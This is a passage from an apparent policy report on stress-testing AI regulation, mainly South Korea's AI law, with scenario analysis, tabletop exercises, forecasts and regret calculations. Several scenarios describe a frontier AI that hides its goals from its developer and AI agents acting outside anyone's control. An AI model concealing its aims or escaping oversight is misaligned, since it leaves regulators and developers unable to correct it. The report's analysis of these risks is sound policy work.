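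The law's condition about the most advanced technology could exclude older models, but only if the ministry decides how far behind the frontier a model must be to be exempt. The EU has put off a similar decision. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had not committed to updating a threshold from 2023, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

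In Open Frontier, the ministry must again deal with the Seoul software company that modified a Chinese model. Limiting the company's duties to its own changes, as BSA proposes, would be fairer but leave nobody responsible for the original training. GO-Science writes that Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems in this scenario, and South Korea's rules would probably have no more.

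The law fits the Augmented Growth scenario best, because AI mostly behaves as intended and allied countries share safety standards. But AI systems are also automatically retrained fairly regularly. A company could assess a model's risks in March and be selling a noticeably different model by June, so the ministry would have to specify how much retraining requires a new assessment.

In Transformation Economy, the ministry knows which two companies to regulate but has little power over them. A country's access to the best AI sometimes depends on its political alignment. The maximum fine of about $20,000 wouldn't deter either company. The law also does very little about unemployment, the main harm in this scenario.

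The rule fails most seriously in Take-Off, because a company could obey it and still cause a catastrophe. The leading system hides its goals from its developer, so the developer could send the ministry an honest risk assessment that was completely wrong. The 24-hour reporting deadline wouldn't help much, because it starts when the company learns about an incident, and in this scenario the warning signs look like isolated faults. South Korea isn't in Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance whose members get limited early access to the system, so its officials would have to wait for the public release.

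The law's incident reporting requirement works best. It is fairly cheap and would give the ministry useful information in all five scenarios, even if the report came late or described only the visible part of the problem. The fine is too small to deter a large developer in any of them. Requiring a local representative helps when the developers are large American companies, but not when a small foreign developer gives its model away.

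The threshold has two weaknesses in every scenario. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that authorities in the EU, the US and the UK rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more compute when running it. None of the laws it compares imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model.

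The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests regulating developers by characteristics such as their annual spending on AI research or compute, with less emphasis on individual models. This would make it harder for a large company to escape regulation by keeping one model just under the limit. California already combines the two approaches. According to the Center for Data Innovation, its law defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but applies the strictest rules only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million.

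A spending test would probably work well in Transformation Economy and would spare small companies in Slow Burn. But it would do nothing in Open Frontier, where both the small Chinese developer and the software company in Seoul might spend too little to be covered. There, the ministry would do better to test the most popular open-weight models itself. It can download them without anyone's permission, and the results would help every Korean company that uses them.

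### When a rule changes the future it is tested in

GO-Science's scenarios leave out new UK policy, so officials can use them as a baseline, like the untreated group in a medical trial, and see what difference adding a policy makes. But the omission makes some of the scenarios strange. In Transformation Economy, unemployment is high and AI is the decisive political issue, yet the government does nothing new. A real government would certainly respond, so officials testing a rule in this scenario should remember that it would compete with emergency measures on jobs for money and parliamentary time.

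The other difficulty is that a rule might change the future in which officials test it. In the Korean version of Open Frontier, 45 companies sell products based on modified open-weight models, and the ministry needs six officials if the law covers them all. Suppose 15 of the companies respond by cutting their extra training to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. The ministry would then receive only 30 submissions and need only four officials. But people would still be using the other 15 models, and the ministry would know less about them than it had planned.

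GO-Science prompts officials to ask whether their proposal makes any scenario more likely, but its steps for stress testing don't cover what to do if the answer is yes. A simple solution is to run the test twice, first with the scenario as written and then with the changes the rule would probably cause. In the second round, the team should change only what its country can affect, or it may assume away the problem the rule has to solve. The following is a rough division of what a country like South Korea or the UK can and can't affect.

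| Uncertainty | What one country can change | What it mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How quickly officials find out what new models can do | How capable the best models are |
| Distribution and access | Which models public bodies buy | Whether foreign developers release their weights |
| Security | How well hospitals and power companies defend themselves | Whether developers can control frontier AI |
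| Adoption | Approval rules, liability and public spending | The price and reliability of foreign models |
| Labour displacement | Retraining, benefits and employment law | How many tasks AI can do more cheaply than people |
| Global cooperation | Which agreements the country joins | Whether the US and China cooperate |

A developer that earns 2% of its revenue in South Korea and leaves the country because of Article 32 might spend 2% less on training. If its training compute was quadrupling every year, this would set it back by ln(1/0.98) / ln 4 = 0.015 years, or about five days. But Korean businesses would lose access to its models. The ministry can therefore keep frontier capability unchanged in the second round, but it has to reconsider domestic adoption.

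Exceptions include the US government, which could slow frontier development directly, and South Korea, which could do so by restricting exports of the memory that AI chips need. A test of an export rule would therefore have to allow for changes in AI capability, although a test of Article 32 would not.

### Simulating a rule's effects

Instead of judging a rule's effects themselves, officials could write the rule into a scenario and ask other people whether the outcome looks less harmful. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, did this for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about some uses of AI:

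1. They asked GPT-4 to write three short stories about each of 50 harms that generative AI could cause in the media, all set in the United States in 2029.
2. They gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50, told it that the law was in force and asked it to rewrite each story.
3. Two of the researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harm. This left 117 pairs of stories about 39 harms.
4. They recruited 234 people in the United States to read three pairs each. Six people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and how specific the harm was to vulnerable groups.

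Average severity fell by 0.38 points, from 3.66 to 3.28. The raters also thought the harms would affect somewhat fewer people. Severity fell by 0.89 for copyright problems, 0.63 for harms to workers and 0.56 for political harms, but did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. The copyright result is weak evidence because it comes from only three pairs of stories, or 18 ratings.

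The bigger problem is that the law's success in the stories depended on what GPT-4 wrote. In one original story, a fake scandal forces a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Real readers often ignore labels, and whoever invented the scandal might not have added one. The ratings therefore measure how people feel about a future in which the law succeeds. A regulator would need to know whether an authority could detect an unlabelled article, which the ratings don't measure.

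Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method to combinations of measures. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media, using measures that lay people had suggested. For political manipulation alone there were 31, which gives 2³¹ or just over two billion possible combinations. They scored each combination as

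*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*.

*M* is the reduction in harm, weighted 65% by severity and 35% by the number of people affected. *C* is the total cost of the measures, as rated by the researchers, and *D* is the average support for the measures among lay people. The researchers put these quantities on a common scale, and a user sets the weights α, β and γ.

Since nobody could rate billions of stories, the researchers used a language model, o3-mini, to rate them and a genetic algorithm to search for good combinations. The algorithm starts with random combinations, mixes the higher-scoring ones, makes occasional random changes, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements. One run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

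When only harm mattered, the best combinations contained 11 measures on average and reduced severity by 1.76 points. When harm and cost mattered equally and public support didn't count, three measures reduced it by 1.67 points, so the eight extra measures added only 0.09. This may reflect diminishing returns, but the language model may also write a happier ending whenever a scenario includes any action. The search also inflates these reductions because it favours stories that scored well by chance. In human ratings, Article 50 had reduced severity by only 0.38 points.

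Cost ratings were essential. When the researchers ignored cost, 67% of runs included at least one measure that an expert considered legally or technically impossible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

Barnett and colleagues asked 109 new participants to rate 18 stories to test whether the model's ratings matched people's. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. The model matched average opinion reasonably well, but 18 stories is a small sample. If the researchers calculated the severity correlation from the 18 averages, the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. The model can't stand in for any particular person, because individuals barely agreed with one another in the earlier study (the score for agreement between raters was only 0.07).

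Even a perfect match would show only that the model can predict how harmful people think a story is. These simulations are an easy way to notice when a rule does nothing to address a harm, but a regulator shouldn't treat a fall of 0.38 points as an estimate of what its rule would achieve.

### What role-played exercises add

Role-played exercises can show whether a ministry's officials would use their powers in a crisis, while a stress test can show only that the ministry has those powers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises that the research organisation RAND developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. They took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in each one 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet.

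In the first turn, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company it had promoted. In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with the same capabilities and few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

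Participants spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis at all, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which they could not independently check. They wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, technical staff who could evaluate a model, and better ways to get information from developers. They suggested that public funding and government contracts could give officials the leverage to demand that information.

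The organisers wrote the loss of control in the second turn into the scenario, so it isn't a finding. The delay in the first turn is more informative, because the organisers didn't tell participants to argue about definitions. It also points to a gap in the Korean stress test, because the table depends on officials recognising a serious incident, and they may not.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write in *Infinite Potential* that games are particularly useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect one another. They ran the same two-hour exercise with four groups, which makes it easier to tell which results depend on the players. Participants acted as senior US security officials after a huge cyberattack, and learned in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Their preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, and a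 response suited to an attack by China was incompatible with one suited to an attack by a rogue AI.

In *Infinite Potential*, another report in the same RAND series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar finding from ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Recommendations depended on judgements such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. A regulator running a stress test could therefore ask each official to write down such assumptions before discussing the rule. Otherwise, a disagreement about AI may look like a disagreement about the rule.

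The Korean ministry could run its own exercise in an afternoon. Officials would first handle an incident involving an American company with a representative in Seoul, then one involving the modified Chinese model. They would have to decide on the spot whether to accept the software company's claim about its extra training. If two groups gave opposite answers, the ministry would know its notice needed a clearer definition.

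### Whether a test has ever changed a rule

There seems to be no published evidence that any of these methods has changed an AI rule. GO-Science doesn't name a policy that changed because of its 2023 scenarios. RAND's reports list what participants wanted, but not what their governments did afterwards. Barnett and colleagues have not yet tried their 2026 method with policymakers.

The nearest case is American and concerns guidance. According to *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. SecurityWeek reported after the first that the agency would use the lessons to write a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, then test the playbook in the second. Using one exercise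 to inform a document and another to test it is sensible, but a playbook doesn't impose legal duties.

Some tests may have changed rules without leaving a public record, since officials often revise drafts before outsiders see them. A regulator could provide the missing evidence with little effort by publishing the draft it tested, the failures it found and the changes it made. In the Korean case, outsiders could then check whether the ministry defined "substantial" changes after the test, and whether it did so because of the test or because BSA complained.

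## What to do when the key quantities are unknown

The stress test of South Korea's AI law found several weaknesses but couldn't show which were worth fixing. Whether a weakness is worth fixing depends on how likely each future is and how much harm the rule's failure would cause in it. Experts dispute both, and nobody can yet measure some of the quantities behind them. A regulator can still make a defensible choice, but the right method depends on what is unknown.

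### Four kinds of unknown

| What people know | AI example | How the scenario method changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts broadly agree on a range | How many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 | The team tests the low and high figures in each scenario |
| Experts dispute the range | When AI will outperform professionals at nearly all office work | Each rival view gets its own scenario, and nobody averages them |
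| Nobody can measure the quantity yet | How much AI speeds up AI research across the whole industry | The scenario describes what officials would see if the quantity were high or low |
| Nobody has listed the factor | A harm that no one has imagined | The authority builds general abilities that don't depend on a particular scenario |

Marchau and colleagues (2019), in the introduction to a textbook on deep uncertainty, use a similar scale with four levels. At level 1, the future is clear enough that analysts only vary their assumptions slightly. At level 2, they can assign probabilities. At level 3, they can list a few plausible futures but can't say how likely each is, and ordinary scenario planning works. At level 4, deep uncertainty, there are either many plausible futures or none that anyone can describe. One AI scenario usually contains quantities at several levels, so it makes more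 sense to assign levels to the quantities than to whole scenarios.

Even an agreed range can be too narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked people to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 among the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the AI experts expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed. A regulator should probably test values some way outside any agreed range.

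The speed-up of AI research is harder, because METR has estimated it at only one company and people disagree about what a measurement would mean. In METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from various hypothetical developments. Some people expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt it would have that much effect. "Research is three times faster" is therefore a poor line in a scenario, since two readers could imagine very different worlds. "New models come out every six weeks, and the agency's guidance is out of date before it is published" would be more useful.

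No scenario can include a factor that nobody has thought of, and morphological analysis doesn't help because it only combines factors already listed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is a distinctive problem with frontier AI, because many potential harms have neither happened nor been properly imagined. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal for computer modelling of AI policy, gives an example from the early debate about AI safety. Its author and others used to argue about whether anyone could keep a dangerous AI confined. In 2016, they learned that OpenAI existed and concluded that it wouldn't try to confine one, a
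 situation they had no plan for.

General preparations are the best defence against such surprises. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. For example, the ability to get a model's records from its developer within a day would be useful to an authority in many futures, including some that nobody has described. Exercises with unexpected shocks can show whether the authority has that ability.

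### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its scenarios, and neither Hobbs and colleagues nor CFG assigns any. Leaving them out makes sense because a probability would draw readers towards the most likely scenario, when the point is to make them consider several. Forecasters also have no track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived.

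The wording of a question can matter enormously too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median in the same survey was 2116. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

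Forecasters reply that officials will weigh the scenarios anyway, without telling anyone. A minister who reads five scenarios and pays to prepare for two of them has made a judgement about the other three that nobody can check. Mengesha and colleagues, who also leave out probabilities, concede that if all the scenarios are treated equally, the choice of scenarios becomes an implicit weighting. An official who gave the five GO-Science scenarios equal weight would be putting the chance of a take-off at 20%, a figure GO-Science never proposed.

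Explicit forecasts can at least be criticised. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

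The two groups look close, but the middle half of the expert forecast covers 26 years, which is far too wide for a regulator to judge whether a rule written in 2027 will still be in force when AGI arrives. Some leaders of frontier AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. People disagree even more about catastrophes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which the 25th and 75th percentiles for extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100.

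Similar forecasts can also rest on incompatible reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, in an earlier round of the panel, some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others thought that better AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring more people. A regulator would want a separate scenario for each view, even if the forecasts were close.

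Published probabilities are easy to misread. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a 2025 result in which the average expert thought 23% of the panel would say the world in 2030 was closest to a scenario of rapid progress, and 28% would choose slow progress. The 23% could mean a 23% chance of a future that everyone would call rapid, or a certainty of an ambiguous future that 23% of people would call rapid, so it isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

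Conditional forecasts avoid much of this dispute because they estimate what would happen in a scenario, not how likely it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast the cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI in 2031. The median expert said $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. A financial regulator could use these figures directly in its own slow and rapid scenarios.

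The best compromise is probably to publish scenarios without probabilities, add conditional forecasts where they exist, and work out how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. Officials often find it easier to say whether a probability is above or below a threshold, such as 10%, than to give an exact figure.

### Calculating regret

Regret compares each option with the best one available in the same scenario. If *C*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of option *a* in scenario *s*, its regret is

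*R*(*a*, *s*) = *C*(*a*, *s*) − min *C*(*b*, *s*), taking the minimum over every available option *b*.

Suppose the medical-devices regulator can wait, impose a full duty now, or impose a light duty now. Under the full duty, manufacturers need approval for every update. Under the light duty, they only report updates and faults at first, but need approval for every update once a trigger is reached. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, including harm to patients, delayed improvements and paperwork, with the regret in brackets.

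| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 200 (120) | 120 |
| Full duty now | 30 (30) | 20 (0) | 80 (0) | 30 |
| Light duty with a trigger | 10 (10) | 25 (5) | 90 (10) | 10 |

The light duty has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the cheapest option in any of the three scenarios. A regulator that looked only at the highest possible cost would choose the full duty, which costs at most £80 million, compared with £90 million for the light duty. Minimising maximum regret leads to a different choice because regret excludes the £80 million that even the cheapest option costs if progress is very fast. The full duty costs only £10 million less than the light duty in that scenario, and £20 million more if progress is slow.

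### How likely very fast progress would have to be

Regret doesn't use probabilities, but we can combine them with the same costs to compare waiting with the light duty. Consider only slow and very fast progress, and let *p* be the probability of very fast progress. The expected cost of waiting is 200*p*. The expected cost of the light duty is 10(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 10 + 80*p*. Waiting has the lower expected cost if 200*p* < 10 + 80*p*, or *p* < 1/12, so somebody who prefers to wait on this basis must believe that the probability of very fast progress is below about 8%.

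A similar calculation shows that the full duty beats the light duty only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Someone who puts the chance of very fast progress at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% would disagree strongly about the future of AI, but both should choose the light duty.

Leaving out the scenario of continued progress makes waiting look better than it is. The light duty is £15 million cheaper than waiting if progress continues, and £10 million more expensive if progress is slow. So even if very fast progress were impossible, waiting would be better only if slow progress were more than 60% likely.

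The £200 million is the least certain figure in the table, because it estimates the harm from AI that doesn't exist yet. If the true figure is £*L* million and the other costs stay the same, waiting is cheaper when *p* < 10/(*L* − 80). But the light duty would probably also cost more if AI did more damage. The last column below therefore assumes that the light duty always costs 45% as much as waiting in the very fast case, as in the original example.

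| Cost of waiting if progress is very fast (£ million) | Break-even probability if the light duty still costs 90 | Break-even probability if it costs 45% as much as waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 15% |
| 200 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 400 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% |

If waiting could cost anywhere from £100 million to £1 billion, the break-even probability could be anywhere from about 1% to 50%. A regulator that can't narrow the range can't give 1 in 12 as the answer.

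The high values also matter more than the low ones. Suppose £100 million and £1 billion are equally likely and the light duty still costs £90 million. The expected cost is £550 million, so the break-even probability is 10/(550 − 80), or about 2%. Averaging the two break-even probabilities in the table would give about 26%, which is far too high.

It can be easier to work backwards and ask how much waiting would have to cost to justify the light duty. Someone who thinks very fast progress has a 5% chance should support the duty if waiting would cost more than 80 + 10/0.05 = £280 million in that scenario. At a 1% chance, the figure is £1,080 million. The regulator could show its staff both figures and ask whether they think the actual cost would be higher or lower than each.

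### Robust decision making

With three options and three scenarios, an official can do all this on paper. Robust decision making extends the approach to thousands of simulated futures. Analysts start with a proposed policy, list the uncertain factors, give each a wide range, and simulate how the policy performs under many combinations of values. They then look for the conditions under which it fails, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again.

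In exploratory modeling, analysts test a policy first and use the conditions that make it fail as their scenarios. The usual order is to write the scenarios first and then test the policy in them. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* compares the two approaches using the game of Othello. One planner works out the whole game from the opponent's most likely moves, and a single unlikely move makes the plan useless. Another planner tests a simple strategy in billions of games, learns that it fails mainly near the end, and prepares for that.

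An invented example for the devices regulator needs only two uncertain factors. Each product could have anywhere from 1 to 24 updates a year, and each review could take 5 to 40 hours. The regulator has 24 assessors for 300 products and can spend 36,000 hours a year on reviews, or 120 hours per product. A rule requiring it to approve every update therefore fails whenever the number of updates per product multiplied by the hours per review exceeds 120. If simulated futures are spread evenly over both ranges, the rule fails in about 73% of them.

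Now suppose the regulator approves only the most important quarter of updates. The rule then fails when the same product exceeds 480, which happens in about 18% of futures. All these failures have more than 12 updates a year and reviews of more than 20 hours. Most, but not all, futures that meet both conditions are failures. A scenario in which updates are frequent and remain slow to check is therefore worth writing in full. Review tools that kept every review below 20 hours would prevent all the failures.

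The 73% and 18% are shares of the simulated futures, not probabilities, and they would change if the regulator chose different ranges. The test also measures only workload. Leaving three-quarters of updates unchecked could let a dangerous one through, so the regulator would need a second measure of failure for harm to patients. Real studies often vary dozens of factors at once, and analysts need software to find the conditions that matter.

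Marchau and colleagues recommend the full method when uncertainty is deep, there are many policy options, and the system is too complex for experts to predict what each option would do. Otherwise, scenario planning may be enough. The devices regulator could probably analyze its staffing problem with a spreadsheet. Simulation would be more useful for a compute threshold, because developers, customers and foreign governments would react to the rule and to one another.

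### The nearest application to AI policy

No published study seems to use simulated futures to test an AI rule in this way. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* also reports no known examples of such modelling in AI governance. The closest is a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, which applies the principles of robust decision making to the question of what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis, but uses people's ratings instead of a simulation.

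They collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To make the scenarios varied, they chose three yes-or-no factors for each threat, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answered five questions:

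- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be, from 1 to 3?
- How much harm would it do to others, from 1 to 3?

The team then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, and another considered only the worst scenarios. Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only in scenarios where it could change the course of a crisis. Containing deployed systems could do this in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions in only 4%.

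Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules continue to agree, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. That would be very useful, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. The team did the rating itself, had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. The rules also agree partly because they all require a capability to be at least moderately effective. The one rule that set a higher standard produced a different ranking.

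Governments would usually need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with only half of them might be little better off than one with none. Mengesha and colleagues also checked their scenarios against the GO-Science set and found that each could happen in at least two of its five worlds. Most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn, however, so a government that expected slow progress might rank its priorities differently.

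### Signposts, triggers and adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of policies with agreed conditions for moving from one to the next. Dutch flood defence planners use this approach. The devices regulator could begin with the light duty, then require approval for the most important updates, and finally require it for every update while hiring more assessors. For each stage, it would work out when the policy would no longer be adequate and choose a signpost to show that this point is approaching. It would then set a trigger that leaves enough time to prepare the next stage.

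If a signpost doubles every *d* months and the next policy takes *T* months to prepare, the trigger should be

(the level at which the current policy fails) × 2^(−*T*/*d*).

In the staffing example, suppose each review takes 30 hours. Approving a quarter of updates then fails at 480/30 = 16 updates per product a year. If hiring takes 12 months and the number of updates doubles every year, the regulator should start hiring at eight updates per product a year. If the number doubles every four months, it should start at two, because waiting until eight would leave only four months to hire. A trigger chosen for slow progress can therefore come too late if progress is fast.

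By the same calculation, some AI triggers may already be too late. Sarma and colleagues propose reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Suppose a new rule must be in force by the time AI can complete a two-week project, or 80 working hours, and takes a year to prepare. If time horizons double every seven months, work on the rule should begin when they reach about 24 hours. At the newer rate of 3.6 months, it should begin at about 8 hours. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. If a ministry waited for AI to complete a two-week project before drafting its rule, the rule would come into force at least a year late.

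Some signposts are also hard to see. A developer or government may keep an important advance secret for as long as possible, so outsiders learn of it only when they need to act. More sensitive triggers give more warning but cause more false alarms. Developers already have their own thresholds for adding safety measures, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these differ between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm when one has been crossed.

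The light duty's £90 million cost in the very fast scenario assumes that the trigger works. Suppose the cost is £210 million if the trigger fails: £200 million from waiting and £10 million for the reporting system. With a failure rate of *f*, the expected cost is £(90 + 120*f*) million. If *f* is above one in six, this exceeds £110 million, and the light duty's maximum regret exceeds the full duty's £30 million. A regulator that doubts it would notice the trigger in five cases out of six should seriously consider the full duty.

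Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers, but warn against letting them set off a response automatically. AI has passed many milestones without much change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant. They also say that annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. Automatic triggers are probably best for cheap, reversible steps, such as demanding more frequent reports, while expensive or permanent steps should get a quick review first.

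The right signpost depends on the policy. For security, Sarma and colleagues would act on demonstrated capabilities, because acting only after widespread use could be too late. For retraining and unemployment benefits, they would respond to changes in jobs and wages. But a ministry can't build a benefits system in the month that unemployment jumps, so it would have to prepare the law and computer systems beforehand.

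Koh and Sanguanmoo give a theoretical argument for rules that change with the evidence. They model a company that is more willing to take risks than its regulator and learns more about its technology than the regulator can. They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by setting a limit on development or deployment, loosening or tightening it as the regulator's own evidence changes, and adding no extra tax below it. The company can respond to bad news before it reaches the limit, and the limit stops the company if it becomes too optimistic.

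In the worst case for the regulator, each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, so the company keeps going when the regulator would have stopped. The absence of a serious incident so far is therefore a poor signpost for relaxing a rule, especially when the harm would probably come as one rare catastrophe. The model is much simpler than AI regulation. It assumes that a technology is either beneficial or harmful and that the regulator can enforce a strict limit, but South Korea couldn't enforce one on an open-weight AI model from abroad.

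### Worst cases and who chooses them

A single extreme scenario can determine the result of a regret calculation. Suppose somebody adds a loss-of-control scenario to the devices example, in which waiting costs 10,000, the light duty 9,950 and the full duty 9,800. The full duty prevents only 2% of the damage, but it now has the lowest maximum regret, at 30, compared with 150 for the light duty. The decision depends on small differences between three very large figures that nobody can estimate.

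If the only possibilities are slow progress and loss of control, the full duty beats the light duty when the chance of losing control is above a break-even probability of 20/170, or about 12%. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two events aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that this scenario alone doesn't justify the full duty. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is 20% would disagree, because that is above the break-even probability.

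People often argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. Evaluation teams and technical staff are useful even if AGI comes late, whereas a lack of safeguards could be disastrous if it comes early. But premature rules can favour large companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument would justify almost any precaution. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend planning for the worst case with risky technologies, but they don't think worst-case planning is often a good guide to policy in general.

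The result depends on the choice of options as much as on the choice of scenarios. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, a ban on updates, which costs 100, 60 and 20 in the three scenarios. The ban has by far the lowest cost if progress is very fast, so it raises the regret of the other options in that scenario. The maximum regrets become 180 for waiting, 60 for the full duty, 70 for the light duty and 100 for the ban. The full duty now ranks ahead of the light duty, although the costs of both are unchanged and the ban itself ranks third. Someone who wants a stricter rule could therefore get it chosen by proposing an even stricter option that nobody will adopt.

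Scenario lists can bias planning unintentionally. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US emergency agency FEMA once used were about terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the agency's list of capabilities. Choosing scenarios by stated factors lets outsiders see what the team considered, though it doesn't remove such bias.

Better data also cannot settle how to value every outcome. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* includes disagreement about this in its definition of deep uncertainty. Manufacturers, patients and hospitals might accept the same estimate of delayed treatments but disagree widely about how much those delays matter. The regulator should therefore publish harm to patients, delays and compliance costs separately before adding them up, and let each group recalculate the table with its own values. If the light duty still has a tolerable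 regret in every version, the regulator can adopt it without deciding whose values are right. If one figure changes the result, the regulator should consult on that figure before choosing a rule.

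## Keeping scenarios current and in use

A regulator that has tested one rule against its scenarios will want them again for the next rule. By then some of the numbers will be out of date, and the officials who knew them best may have changed jobs. Somebody has to revise the scenarios, and officials need a reason to use them again.

The best-known research on why officials use some analyses and ignore others comes from environmental policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) name three qualities that an analysis needs. It is salient if it is relevant to a choice the reader has to make, credible if the reader finds its facts and methods technically sound, and legitimate if the reader thinks the process was fair and took account of the right people's interests. All three depend on the reader. For example, CFG's decision to exclude industry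 may make its scenarios more legitimate to a patients' group but less so to a software manufacturer.

An analysis needs a minimum level of each quality, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. Its intended readers, the countries in the international biodiversity treaty, largely ignored it because it didn't answer their questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked hard on credibility in its early years, but participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

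Improving one quality of a scenario exercise can damage another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect political interference. Experts who keep officials at a distance may answer questions that no official needs answered. Sometimes one step improves every quality, as when a radiologist joins a workshop, corrects a technical mistake and raises a problem that the devices regulator had missed.

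Oliver and Pearce note in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?* that people's beliefs and values shape which evidence they consider relevant. An official who thinks AI is mostly hype may read the Slow Burn scenario carefully and skim Take-Off.

Policy-makers might use different criteria. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which draws on over seventy interviews about urban water policy, argues that these three qualities mainly reflect how scientists see the problem. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Cash and colleagues treat timing as part of salience, but for AI it probably deserves separate attention.

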